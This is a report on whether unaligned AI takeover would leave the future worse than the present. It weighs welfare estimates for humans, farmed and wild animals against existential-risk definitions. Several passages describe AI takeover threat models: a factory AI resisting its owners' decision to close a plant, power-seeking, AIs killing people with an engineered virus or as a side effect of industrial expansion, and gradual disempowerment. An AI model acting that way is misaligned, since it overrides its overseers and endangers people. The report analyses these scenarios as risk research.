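# Would Unaligned AI Make the Future Worse than the Present, and What Follows for Ranking Existential Risks?

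## What does it mean to say unaligned AI would make the future worse?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose goals are the ones their makers, or people at large, wanted them to have. An unaligned AI has other goals. Suppose a company trains an AI to run its factories, and the AI comes to pursue output regardless of what the owners later want. If the owners decide to close a plant, the AI has a reason to stop them, and if it is capable enough it may succeed. More generally, Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, works from the hypothesis that an AI able to plan and to understand its situation will by default have reason to gain and keep power, because power helps with so many goals.

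In this report, AI takeover means that unaligned AI gains lasting control over the future against human wishes. Humans may or may not survive, and the control may lie with one system or with many. Carlsmith draws an analogy to chimpanzees, which are powerless next to humans even though no single person or institution rules the world.

Most writers on AI risk treat takeover as one of the worst things that could happen. Others reply that AI successors might live well, or that humans might use the same power badly. Both sides often call a future "worse" without saying what it is worse than.

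### Four states of the world

Four letters keep the comparisons apart.

- P is the present world.
- H is a future under human control.
- M is a future under unaligned AI.
- E is a future in which humanity has died out and no AI has replaced it.

H and M each cover many futures. H includes a free and flourishing interstellar civilisation, but also a permanent worldwide dictatorship. M includes lifeless machinery spread across the galaxy, but also a vast society of contented digital minds. When a letter stands for a number, that number is an expected value, the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability.

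P is a world at one moment, while the other three may last for billions of years, so P needs an adjustment. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses a "present-day" future, in which the most relevant features of today's world continue for as long as the future it is compared with. He counts only human lives in it, and this choice matters a good deal. Wherever totals are compared below, P means this extended present.

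The stakes of a risk are the value of the future if the catastrophe does not happen minus its value if it does. The stakes are H − M for AI takeover and H − E for extinction by an asteroid.

### Whose welfare counts

A moral patient is a being whose welfare or interests matter for its own sake. On most views, a dog is one and a thermostat is not. It is unsettled whether an AI could be one. According to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a total utilitarian who values experience would count an AI if it were conscious, and one who values the satisfaction of preferences would count it if it had preferences. Neither test requires being human. Carlsmith thinks people currently have very little idea how to tell which artificial systems would pass.

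Total utilitarianism is the view that an outcome is better the greater the total welfare of all beings in it. On this view, ten billion good lives are better than five billion equally good ones, even though nobody in the smaller world misses the other five billion.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, often those who already exist. A couple who decide not to have a child harm no one, however happy the child would have been. Extinction is therefore bad for the people it kills, but not for the later generations it prevents from existing.

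Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness. Someone with such a view might refuse to create a thousand blissful lives if that also meant creating one life in agony. People with these views worry most about s-risks, which are risks of far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. For example, a civilisation might run trillions of digital minds in misery because their labour is useful.

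### Three ways to be worse than the present

"Takeover would leave the world worse than it is now" can mean at least three things. Let N(t) be the number of moral patients alive in year t and w(t) their average welfare that year. The claim may mean that the *level* of welfare, w(t), will be lower at some later date than it is today. It may mean that *total* welfare, the sum of N(t) × w(t) over all years, will be lower than if present conditions continued. Or it may mean that takeover will be worse *for particular people*, such as those now alive.

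A future can be worse than the present in one of these three senses and better in another. Suppose an AI civilisation has a million times as many minds as exist today, and their average welfare is half of today's but still above zero. The level has fallen by half, while the total has risen 500,000-fold. If the AI instead keeps a million humans in perfect comfort for a thousand years, after which everything dies, the level rises and the total falls sharply. If an AI painlessly kills everyone on Earth and replaces them with happier beings, the level and the total both rise, but the change is a disaster for about eight billion people.

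A claim about levels also depends on whose welfare is averaged. Life might get much worse for humans while the average over all moral patients improves, or the other way round.

On the total view, an empty universe has a value of zero because it contains no lives to add up. E is therefore worse than the present only if P is above zero. Whether it is above zero is disputed, mainly because of animals. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that some people think early human extinction would be a net gain even on total utilitarian grounds, given what humans do to other species. People with suffering-focused views have a separate reason to doubt that P is above zero, since they think happy lives do less to outweigh miserable ones.

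E need not be empty. Animals would probably outlive humanity for a while, and there may be aliens. Another intelligent species might also evolve on Earth, but *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, judges this possibility too speculative to affect priorities much. Greaves deals with these cases by defining the value of humanity's future as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This definition excludes pleasures that distant aliens would have had anyway, but still counts human effects on animals. On that scale, E is zero by definition.

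### The comparison that sets priorities

The value of preventing a takeover depends on H − M, because prevention leads to whatever humans go on to do (H) rather than preserving the present for ever. So we can't conclude from M being worse than P that preventing takeover is urgent, or from M being better than P that takeover is nothing to fear.

Here are three invented sets of numbers, with E at zero in each.

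| Case | P | H | M | M − P | H − M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 10 | 1,000 | 50 | +40 | 950 |
| Decline | 10 | 3 | 2 | −8 | 1 |
| Tyranny | 10 | −20 | 4 | −6 | −24 |

In Boom, humans would go on to build a future a hundred times better than today, whereas the AI builds one five times better. The AI's future is a great improvement on the 2020s, but it is still 95 per cent less valuable than the one humans would have built.

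In Decline, humans keep control but still make the world worse. The world after an AI takeover is much worse than today's, so it is correct to say that takeover makes things worse than they are now. But most of that loss happens even without a takeover, so preventing one makes the future only one point better.

In Tyranny, human control ends in lasting cruelty. The AI's world is worse than the present but better than the other available futures, H and an empty universe, so anyone who stopped the takeover would do harm without meaning to.

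The numbers are not evidence about the real world, but they illustrate why you can't reliably infer the size, or even the sign, of H − M from the sign of M − P. MacAskill makes the related point that a future in which humanity survives could be wonderful by today's standards and still fall far short of what was possible. In his diagram of possible futures, he places the present and a "common-sense utopia" (roughly, today's society without its most glaring flaws) close together near the bottom. He also puts takeover alongside extinction among the futures of roughly zero value, which amounts to assuming that M is close to E. Much of the dispute in the literature is about whether that assumption is right.

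### Existential catastrophe

The field's standard definitions already include this comparison with the alternative. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord later defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a definition Carlsmith borrows. This report uses the term for the permanent destruction of most of that potential, by extinction or otherwise. All three definitions measure the loss against what could have been rather than against how things are today.

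In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) counts as existential catastrophes not only extinction but also the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that rules the Earth for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. The eruption causes the extinction, but most of the damage was done when the regime took hold. If there was always a slim chance of escape, it is awkward to ask whether humanity's potential was "permanently" lost at that point. They therefore propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

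Greaves turns that idea into an inequality, with extinction as the yardstick. In simplified form, and in the letters used here, takeover is an existential catastrophe if

H − M > α(H − E),

where α is some large fraction. (Her own formula starts from the expected value of the future as it now looks, which already mixes futures with and without a takeover.) She suggests 90 per cent for α and thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable. In Boom, takeover destroys 950 of the 1,000 points that extinction would destroy, so it qualifies on either figure. In Decline it destroys one point of three and does not qualify. In Tyranny the test breaks down, because extinction itself would be an improvement. Greaves accepts this limit: anyone who thinks early extinction is not very bad needs a different yardstick.

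So the definitions leave open whether AI takeover is an existential catastrophe. Greaves says that replacing humans with another kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the new beings have the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. Even an AI that feels nothing might create large numbers of beings who live well. Similarly, in a passage that *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes, Ord asks readers to take "humanity" as including any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. An AI civilisation that responds to moral reasons might then carry on humanity's potential, though one that doesn't would be harder to count as part of humanity.

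Carlsmith is unusually open about this gap. The last of the six steps in his argument is the separate claim that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He allows that someone optimistic about what unaligned AIs would build should think the loss smaller. Such a person might believe that intelligent agents converge on similar goals, or hope that the AIs would be conscious and satisfied, or would turn out partly aligned.

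### Astronomical waste

Much of the case for giving existential risk priority over nearly everything else goes back to one short paper. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. An advanced civilisation might draw 10<sup>42</sup> computer operations per second from each star, and simulating a human mind takes perhaps 10<sup>17</sup>. At those rates, the supercluster could support about 10<sup>38</sup> human lives per century, so each second of delay loses about 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives. Counting only biological humans, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

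Bostrom concluded that a total utilitarian should care far more about safety than about speed, even though this argument seems to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could cause or prevent would last years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The argument assumes that future lives will be worth living, that more good lives are better roughly in proportion to their number, and that later lives do not count for much less than earlier ones. It does not strictly require utilitarianism.

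According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the phrase, Bostrom used it for the value lost by expanding late, but writers now mostly use it for the value lost by never expanding or by expanding badly.

The arithmetic fits extinction best. If an asteroid wipes out humanity, nobody is left to use the stars, and the loss is the whole of H − E. Unaligned AI may leave a civilisation behind, and Barnett objects in *The standard case for delaying AI* that this undercuts the usual appeal to astronomical waste. The objection has some force, because Bostrom's larger figure counts minds that run on computers, and an AI civilisation could supply those at least as well as a human one.

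But less follows from this than one might expect. Replacing H − E with H − M shrinks the tolerable delay in proportion. If M were worth half of H, avoiding one percentage point of takeover risk would justify a delay of up to five million years. If M were worth 99 per cent of H, the figure would still be 100,000 years. On the total view, then, a modest shortfall in M is enough to support the case for patience. That case would fail if we had reason to think that M is at least as good as H, or if we knew so little about both that the expected difference was zero.

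### Where the present does matter

P has no place in H − M, but it bears on the question in other ways.

What people have done with the power they already have is evidence about H, because it is the best available guide to what they would do with more. Bostrom relies on this inference when he calls it a weak assumption that future lives will be worth living. His reasons are that people commonly think most human lives are worth living now, and that a society able to settle a supercluster could surely provide at least the minimum that a decent life needs. The inference is reasonable for humans but less secure for other beings they might create or farm, and it gives little indication of how far above zero H would be.

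The present is also the baseline for people now alive. On a person-affecting view, we compare how their lives would go under takeover with how they would otherwise have gone, and their current lives are the natural place to start. Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. He judged that loss very large but of the same order as the losses from world poverty, hunger and disease. He added that if some people now alive might survive to enjoy enormously long and rich lives, extinction would deprive them of that chance, and so would technological progress so slow that they died of old age first. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to trade speed against safety in a way that a total utilitarian does not.

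Finally, people can keep the present for a time by delaying advanced AI. Delay adds some years of P before H or M arrives, perhaps with better odds. It also has option value, because people keep the power to choose later, with better knowledge. A town that leaves a wood standing this year can still cut it down next year, but once the wood is gone the town can no longer choose to keep it. A good part of Carlsmith's case rests on this option value. He does not claim that humans have a deep right to rule over the AIs they build, and he thinks that sharing power with them may eventually be right. But he wants people to make that choice on purpose, once they understand what is at stake, rather than have it forced on them by systems they have lost control of. The option is worth less if people would use the extra time badly, or if other disasters are likely to strike in the meantime.

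## How good is the world today?

Most people report fairly good lives, and on most measures human lives have improved for decades. But farms hold several times as many animals as there are people, many of them in conditions that make a good life unlikely, and wild animals far outnumber both. Whether the present world (P) is better than an empty one depends largely on how those animals fare and how much their welfare matters.

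### Human lives

Every year the polling company Gallup asks roughly 1,000 people in each of more than 130 countries to rate their lives. Our World in Data's *Self-reported life satisfaction* explains that interviewers tell them to picture a ladder with the best possible life for them at 10 and the worst at 0. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by the average answer. In 2026 Finland came first with 7.764, according to Workplace Insight's *Finland is yet again the world’s happiest country. UK and Canada slide*. The data website Mappr lists Afghanistan last with 1.446 and Sierra Leone second to last with 3.251.

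Average happiness is still rising worldwide, though Deseret News' *World is happier but not most Western countries* (2026) notes that it is falling in most of the West. In Forbes' *The 25 Happiest Countries In The World* (2026), Gallup's chief executive, Jon Clifton, says that most of the world's young people are happier than 20 years ago.

Material conditions have improved more clearly. The number of people living on less than $3 a day, the World Bank's threshold for extreme poverty, fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026. UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* puts the 2026 figure slightly higher, at 826 million, or one person in ten, and reports that the share has fallen by only three percentage points since 2015. According to Mahler's *Extreme Poverty* (2026), progress is now the slowest in decades, and more than half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty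 is increasing. The United Nations estimates that global life expectancy was about 73 years in 2024, more than eight years longer than in 1995.

### Where zero lies

None of these figures shows whether a life is good or bad overall. On Gallup's ladder, 0 is the worst possible life for the respondent. A life in which good and bad balance would sit somewhere above 0, but the ladder doesn't mark where.

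To add up welfare, we need to know the neutral point, the level at which living is no better and no worse for a person than not existing. If it is 5, the middle of the scale, then extending the lives of people who report less than 5 would be bad. Dupret and Plant (2026) point out in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* that there are many such people. If the neutral point is 0, even a life of constant agony could never count as bad, because nobody can report less than 0. A number in between avoids both results, but it is hard to give a principled reason for any particular one.

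Some researchers have therefore asked the public. Dupret and Plant collected eight results, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. Much of the spread comes from how the question is worded. In *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, a pilot study by the Happier Lives Institute, respondents said on average that they would be neither satisfied nor dissatisfied at 5.3, and indifferent between being alive and being dead at 1.3. So people can consider a life unsatisfying but still well worth living.

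Which of those two questions matters more depends on what welfare is. If welfare is happiness, 5 on a *happiness* scale is a reasonable neutral point, because someone at 5 is neither happy nor unhappy. If welfare is how people judge their own lives, Dupret and Plant suggest that each person may get to decide where their life stops being worth continuing.

They also show how much the choice of neutral point can matter. If someone would live another 30 years at 7 out of 10, saving their life adds 60 points (two a year) with the neutral point at 5, but 150 points (five a year) with the neutral point at 2.

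Adding scores across people also assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's and that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. *A Happy Probability* (2024) reviews the evidence and concludes that any departures from these assumptions are too small to change most practical conclusions. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) is more cautious about comparing countries, because researchers had not established with recent global data that the standard questions give comparable answers.

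### How many people have bad lives?

In chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill uses several kinds of survey to estimate how many people's lives contain more bad than good.

One method is to compare life satisfaction scores with a neutral point. MacAskill found only two small studies of where that point lies. One put it at 0.6 in Ghana and Kenya, and the other between 1 and 2 in Britain. On those figures, roughly 5 to 10 per cent of people fall below it. *Global life satisfaction distribution* models the spread of scores in 142 countries, and 6 per cent of people fall below neutral in that model if the neutral point is about 0.95. A higher neutral point would raise the share by different amounts in different places. In Britain, only around 1 per cent of people report a score below 2, according to official figures cited in *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026),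 whereas in Afghanistan the average score is below 2.

Another study asked people whether they would skip what they were doing if they could, with the same outcome and no bad consequences. Someone making tea, for example, would blink and find themselves drinking it. People chose to skip about 40 per cent of their waking hours. A blog post, *40% of the average life isn’t worth living* (2022), takes this to mean that almost six and a half hours a day were not really worth experiencing, though its author could not find the original study.

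That reading probably goes too far. Someone may skip a mildly pleasant hour at work because they want the evening to come sooner. And when the researchers weighed the hours people would skip against the hours they would keep, the bad outweighed the good for only about 12 per cent of people.

Researchers have also asked people directly whether their lives contain more happiness or more suffering. In the United States, 16 per cent of respondents said more suffering, 40 per cent said more happiness, and 44 per cent said about the same of each. Nine per cent wished they had never been born. The results of a survey in India were similar.

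Most people's lives are probably at least neutral, and about one in ten is probably worse than that. But these proportions can't show whether total human welfare is positive, because they leave out how bad the worst lives are. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, think the total is positive on a large majority of views that judge actions by their consequences. They add that this could be wrong if the worst-off people suffer much more intensely than the majority enjoy their lives.

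### Farmed and wild animals

There are about three or four farmed land animals and 13 farmed fish for every person alive, according to Brauner and Grosse-Holz. With eight billion people, that makes roughly 28 billion land animals and 100 billion fish. Wild vertebrates outnumber people by about 10,000 to one, and insects and spiders by between 100 million and 10 billion to one.

These counts date from 2018 and rely mostly on estimates by Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering. The number of farmed animals has probably risen since. Meat consumption per person had been growing for more than 50 years when Brauner and Grosse-Holz wrote, and the human population is growing too. Switching from beef to chicken raises the count further, because it takes many chickens to supply as much meat as one cow. Consumption per person has fallen in some places, such as Germany between 2011 and 2015.

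About 93 per cent of farmed animals live on factory farms. Breeders have made broilers, chickens raised for meat, so heavy that their joints can't support them, and the birds may be in pain for the last two weeks of their lives. Farmers often confine pigs, hens and veal calves for weeks in spaces where they can hardly move. However, farmed animals usually have enough food and water, and domesticated breeds tend to be less stressed than wild animals.

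Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the average life on a factory farm is probably bad, but experts disagree about particular animals. The book *Compassion, by the Pound* rates the lives of caged hens and pigs as negative, and those of beef cattle, dairy cows, free-range hens and broilers as positive. Other experts dispute the rating for broilers in particular.

Much less is known about how well wild animals live. Large mammals may live fairly well, but most wild animals are small, and many belong to species that produce huge numbers of young, most of which soon die, often painfully. Anyone who thinks that a newly hatched insect can suffer will probably judge the total welfare of wild animals to be negative, though people who doubt that insects feel anything can leave most of these animals out of the count.

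### Moral weights

To add a chicken's welfare to a person's, we need a way to convert one into the other. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimates an animal's *welfare range*, which is the distance between the best and the worst it can experience, as a fraction of the same distance for a human. The researchers look for traits that plausibly go with stronger feelings, such as anxiety-like behaviour, and check the evidence for each trait in each species. They then turn the results into numbers in several ways, combine those numbers, and allow for the chance that the animal feels nothing.

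*Prioritising animal welfare over global health and development?* reports a median estimate of 0.332 for chickens. That would mean that a chicken's best and worst experiences are about a third as far apart as a human's. But the 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.002 and 0.869, which differ by a factor of more than 400.

A welfare range shows how much welfare an animal *could* have, not how much it has. A chicken with a given range could be miserable or content, so someone still has to assess its actual life. That assessment is about as fragile as the estimate of the range. *Prioritising animal welfare* counts a conventional broiler chicken's life as bad on the assumption that "disabling" pain is 100 times as bad as milder "hurtful" pain. If it is only 10 times as bad, the same life counts as good.

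Critics can point to surprising results, such as an estimate from this line of work that gives a shrimp 8 per cent of a human's welfare range, whereas a comparison of neuron counts would give it about one millionth. Kyle Fish, who has published a tally of human and farmed-animal welfare, replies to critics of such weights that people's intuitions about other species are probably biased. He thinks the weights he used are far from perfect but the best available by a decent margin. He has a point about intuitions, since a person who finds 8 per cent absurd may simply be unused to thinking about shrimp, but the estimate could still be wrong.

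### A tally in three steps

Standard cost-benefit analysis counts animals mostly for their value to people. *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions* (Dusel and Wieck, 2025) reviews ways to include the animals' own perspective. *Existence Value*, a set of slides by an economist, lists what is needed to add human and animal welfare together: a common scale for human welfare, a neutral point for humans, and a rate for converting the welfare of farmed animals into human terms. The following tally uses rough values for all three and gives results per living person.

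If humans have an average ladder score of 5.5, each person has 3.5 points of welfare a year with the neutral point at 2, 0.5 with it at 5, and −0.55 with it at 6.05, the highest figure Dupret and Plant found. So the human total could itself be negative, but only if we accept an outlying estimate. We use a neutral point of 2 and count 3.5 points as one unit, which gives humans +1.

Including farmed land animals could make the total negative. *Prioritising animal welfare over global health and development?* estimates that broilers, even in improved conditions, are 1.42 times as badly off as the average human is well off, relative to what each species can experience. Multiplying by the broilers' welfare range of 0.332 gives −0.47 units per bird. If every farmed land animal has the same welfare as these broilers, and there are 3.5 of them per person, they contribute −1.65 and the total falls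 to −0.65.

The sign of the total depends on the welfare range and the neutral point. A welfare range above about 0.2 makes the total negative, while at the low estimate of 0.002 the animals subtract only 0.01. Moving the neutral point from 2 to 5 would cut the human contribution to a seventh, and a welfare range of 0.03 would then cancel it. If each fish contributes −0.05 units, which is a guess, thirteen fish contribute another −0.65.

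Finally, we add wild animals. To keep the sum short, we include only insects and spiders, at a billion per person. A small insect has perhaps 100,000 neurons and a human has about 86 billion, so we give each insect or spider one millionth of a human's weight. If their lives, before weighting, are 1 per cent as good as the average human's, a billion of them add 10 units. They subtract 10 if their lives are instead bad by the same amount.

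| Step | Number per person | Units each | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Farmed land animals | 3.5 | −0.47 | −1.65 | −0.65 |
| Farmed fish | 13 | −0.05 | −0.65 | −1.3 |
| Insects and spiders, if slightly good | 1 billion | +0.00000001 | +10 | +8.7 |
| Insects and spiders, if slightly bad | 1 billion | −0.00000001 | −10 | −11.3 |

The last two rows are alternatives. The total starts positive and turns negative when farmed animals are added. Its final value depends on a guess about how good or bad a fly's life is.

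The first three rows also show how the total welfare of humans and farmed animals could fall even while human lives improve. This can happen if farmed animals have bad lives and their number per person keeps growing. Fish describes his findings as highly uncertain, and says that human extinction could still be bad even if the findings were much more certain.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a model for a slightly different purpose, to estimate the value of a civilisation like today's spreading through space. The result is positive if they weight animals by neuron count and negative if they use its square root. Taking the square root narrows the gap between large and small brains, so an insect with a millionth of a human's neurons gets a thousandth of a human's weight. In the table above, that change would turn the insects' 10 units into 10,000.

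In the table, insects determine whether the total is positive or negative even when animals are weighted only by neuron count. This isn't true of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, which can give a positive result because it also includes assumptions about such things as the future ratio of insects to humans and the chance that people will eventually improve wild animals' lives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz have little confidence in these assumptions and say that changing them could make the result negative. They conclude that the value of such a future is unclear, and their case for reducing extinction risk rests mainly on other arguments.

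For the comparison with human extinction (E), the last step needs correcting, because Greaves's scale counts only the human *effect* on wild animals. According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, that effect has mainly been to reduce the animals' numbers by destroying habitats. If wild lives are bad on average, this counts in humanity's favour. Suppose there would be 10 per cent more insects without people. The last step then contributes +1 instead of −10 if insects have slightly bad lives, and −1 instead of +10 if they have slightly good ones. On these numbers the total stays below zero in both cases, but the farms are now the reason.

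### Should welfare be added up?

This arithmetic assumes that good experiences in one life can make up for bad ones in another. Magnus Vinding objects in *Critique of MacAskill’s “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* that one can value happiness and still deny that any amount of it outweighs extreme suffering. Happiness and suffering might be separate dimensions rather than two ends of one scale. On that view, a positive total for P would be little comfort, because the worst lives in it would be just as bad.

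A related objection is that nobody experiences the total. A caged hen gains nothing from a human family's happiness. Utilitarians can reply that almost every public policy helps some people and leaves others worse off, and that we still have to choose even if we refuse to compare the gains with the losses.

Other people accept that each chicken matters but think the value of additional chickens levels off, because otherwise enough contented chickens would be worth more than everyone else alive. Such a limit would also keep insects from dominating the total. But it would mean that the suffering of the ten-billionth caged hen hardly matters, even though she suffers as much as the first.

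One commenter on the Happier Lives Institute's pilot study challenged the neutral point. The commenter has a chronic illness that causes constant suffering, and does not accept that there is a level of suffering beyond which they should not live. They agree that it is wrong to create animals for a miserable life on a factory farm, but they think continuing a life is different from starting one, so a single rating for each state of being can't describe both. If they are right, a negative total for P might be a reason to regret how many bad lives people create, but it would not imply that anyone already alive would be better off dead.

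### Knowledge, art and justice

A welfare total also leaves out things that some people value for their own sake. A mathematical proof may be worth having even if it makes nobody happier, and a second copy adds nothing, so its value doesn't grow with the population as welfare does. People who value such things can rate P above an empty universe even if the welfare total is negative. They still need to decide how much suffering a proof or a symphony can offset, and there is no agreed rate.

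Considering justice can instead make the world seem worse, because an empty universe would have no slavery, though it would also have no fair trials. Anyone who thinks that people wrong animals by factory farming them will also count billions of injustices a year, in addition to the animals' suffering.

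## Would people alive today be worse off under unaligned AI?

For people alive today, an AI takeover would be worse than the present if it killed most of them or left the survivors with much poorer lives, but neither outcome is certain. Developing advanced AI before anyone knows whether it will be aligned is also a gamble for them, because it might cure ageing or kill everyone. Published views on how much risk they should accept range from one in 100,000 to 97 per cent.

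### How a takeover could kill people

An AI might kill people to take over. Releasing an engineered virus, for example, would stop humans from launching missiles, sabotaging data centres or building a rival AI. Human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's population, which gives some hope that an AI takeover would too, but an AI with enough robots wouldn't need people to rule over, as a coup leader normally does. An AI that gathers power gradually may gain little from violence, because mass killing early on would provoke humans to fight back, and later the AI would be powerful enough not to need it. The danger is probably greatest from AIs that are strong enough to attempt a takeover but too weak to be sure of success. Several rogue AIs would be more dangerous than one, since only one of them has to find mass killing useful.

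An AI might also kill people without any ill will, as a side effect of what it builds. If its goal is to get as much computing power as possible, it may cover the Earth with factories and power plants until their waste heat boils the oceans.

Finally, an AI might have a goal that calls for killing people or greatly changing them. Training could leave it with an odd preference about humans, such as that everyone approve of it, and rewiring their brains might be the surest way to satisfy that preference. This seems the least likely of the three routes, though extreme preferences of this kind could cause suffering on a vast scale, which the next section discusses.

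In one informal estimate, roughly 25 per cent of AI takeovers lead to human extinction: about 15 per cent through industrial expansion, 5 per cent through the fight for control and 4 per cent through a motive to kill. In the other 75 per cent, about 35 per cent of people die on average, so expected deaths come to about half of everyone alive (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51). The estimate's author calls the subject very speculative, and later raised the chance that expansion kills most people from about 25 per cent to 35 per cent. The deaths include people whom the AI changes beyond recognition and people whose brains it copies into a computer in a way they would reject on reflection.

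### Would an AI spare people?

The estimated number of survivors is so high mainly because an AI would need few resources to spare people. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved everyone in, and then carry on. The delay would very likely be less than a year and perhaps less than a month. For an AI that expects to use other galaxies for billions of years, that would probably mean losing less than a billionth of its eventual resources. Keeping people only as software copies, or uploads, might take closer to a trillionth. Keeping the Earth habitable would take more than building shelters, though probably still less than a billionth.

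An AI might accept this loss because it cares slightly about humans, who are central to the data it learned from. It might also spare them for trade, since aliens it meets later could value living humans and offer something in return. A stranger possibility is acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate cooperate because each can predict how the other reasons. An AI might then spare humans because distant civilisations that care about such beings would do something it wants in exchange. The estimate puts somewhat more weight on trade than on kindness.

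Critics reply that a billionth of the reachable universe may still be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. Whether an AI would give that up for humans depends on what "caring slightly" means. Some people give 1 per cent of their income to charity however rich they become, and an AI with that kind of concern would set aside a small share of its resources for humans. But slight concern could also be like the preference of someone who likes tea a little and coffee a lot, and so orders coffee every time. Such an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still have a use it prefers for every atom that humans need.

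Both sides agree that a weak preference of the tea-drinker's kind wouldn't save anyone, but they disagree about how likely unaligned AI is to have the charitable kind. Those who think it likely point out that humans often have it. Even fairly committed utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy, or wipe out harmless aliens to take their planet. Critics answer that humans are only one example, and that minds formed under different conditions will probably have different desires.

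Even a charitable AI might not keep people alive in a way they would welcome. It might care slightly about so many other things that it leaves nothing for humans, or it might satisfy its interest in them with something that takes fewer resources, such as altered humans or stored copies that it never runs. Aliens might also prefer buying a pristine recording to buying a living society.

Keeping humans alive would take so few of an AI's resources that an AI with the right kind of concern could easily do it, but this does little to show that an AI would have such concern. A later estimate by the same author gives about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough to spend even a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. It gives about a 75 per cent chance that trade would provide a sufficient incentive, if AIs care about acausal trade and nobody outbids those who want humans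 kept alive. Both figures, like the total of half of humanity, are guesses that aren't based on measurements. We can reasonably doubt that everyone would die, but we can't count on surviving.

### Living without power

Survivors would live in a world they didn't control, and they might lose control without a fight. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes how competition could cause this, a process often called gradual disempowerment. A company that lets an AI make its decisions can act faster and more cheaply than one that waits for its managers, so cautious companies lose business and eventually follow. Armies face the same pressure, because an opponent who waits for human approval reacts too slowly. Once machines can do every job, people find work only while they cost less than a machine. Each step can be voluntary even though few people would have chosen the result,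 which Growiec and Prettner expect to be irreversible.

People could be powerless under unaligned AI and still be very rich. *Astronomical Waste* estimates that the Virgo Supercluster contains 10 trillion stars, so a billionth of it would give eight billion people 10,000 stars to share. An AI that gave humans even this much, along with good medicine, would make them far wealthier than anyone is today.

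Arguably, people living under unaligned AI would be no worse off than people are now. Hardly anyone today has much influence over the world. A farmer who lives on less than $3 a day under a dictator has little political power to lose, and might gain food, health and leisure. An AI could also decide what happens to the galaxies while leaving people free to choose their own friends, religion and pastimes. If welfare is happiness, losing control over the future harms people only to the extent that it makes them less happy.

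But their comfort would depend on the AI's continued goodwill. Rulers have often had to treat people tolerably because they needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers. People whom the AI didn't need couldn't protect themselves by striking or refusing to fight, and they would have no court to appeal to. Many people also want humans to run human affairs, and would think less of their own lives if an AI were in charge, however comfortable they were. If welfare is how people judge their lives, that judgement counts against such a future even if it is pleasant. The argument about goodwill seems stronger, because it applies even to people who don't care about power for its own sake.

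Growiec and Prettner's scenarios show how this dependence could end badly. They model five ways for a takeover to fail:

- The AI doesn't care about humans at all, and people die at once.
- It pursues too narrow a measure of human welfare, which leaves out something vital such as fresh water or oxygen.
- Its measure is too wide, and includes something deadly, such as an addictive drug that nobody had met before.
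- Growth has side effects that mount until they threaten everyone. These include pollution and weapons, but also the loss of agency, purpose and social ties.
- The AI stops working, and people can't run the machines they have come to rely on.

In the last four cases, people may prosper for a long time before disaster comes, so someone who checked on their welfare ten years after the takeover might conclude that it had been good for them.

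People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If an AI takeover killed half of them, the survivors would need to expect more than 80 further years at today's quality of life for people to be better off on average. An AI that killed half of humanity and otherwise left people as they are would therefore make them worse off on average. If it also cured ageing, it could make them better off on average, and an AI already willing to spend resources on keeping the survivors alive could probably do this with few additional resources. But that average would include four billion deaths, and a person-affecting view gives no obvious reason to think that longer lives for some people compensate for the killing of others.

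### Growth against extinction

The comparison so far has been between the present and a takeover. Deciding whether to build advanced AI is different, because the AI may turn out to be aligned. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. He treats an AI disaster as the death of everyone and gives being dead a value of zero, so his model leaves out people who survive a takeover but have no power.

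In Jones's simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent but carries a small chance of killing everyone. To compare the two, Jones values a year of life at about six years of consumption, since standard American estimates put it at around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. At an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, another year of AI costs 6 per cent of annual consumption (1 per cent of six years' worth), which is less than the 10 per cent gain, so it is worth continuing. At 2 per cent, the cost rises to 12 per cent and society should stop at once. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration.

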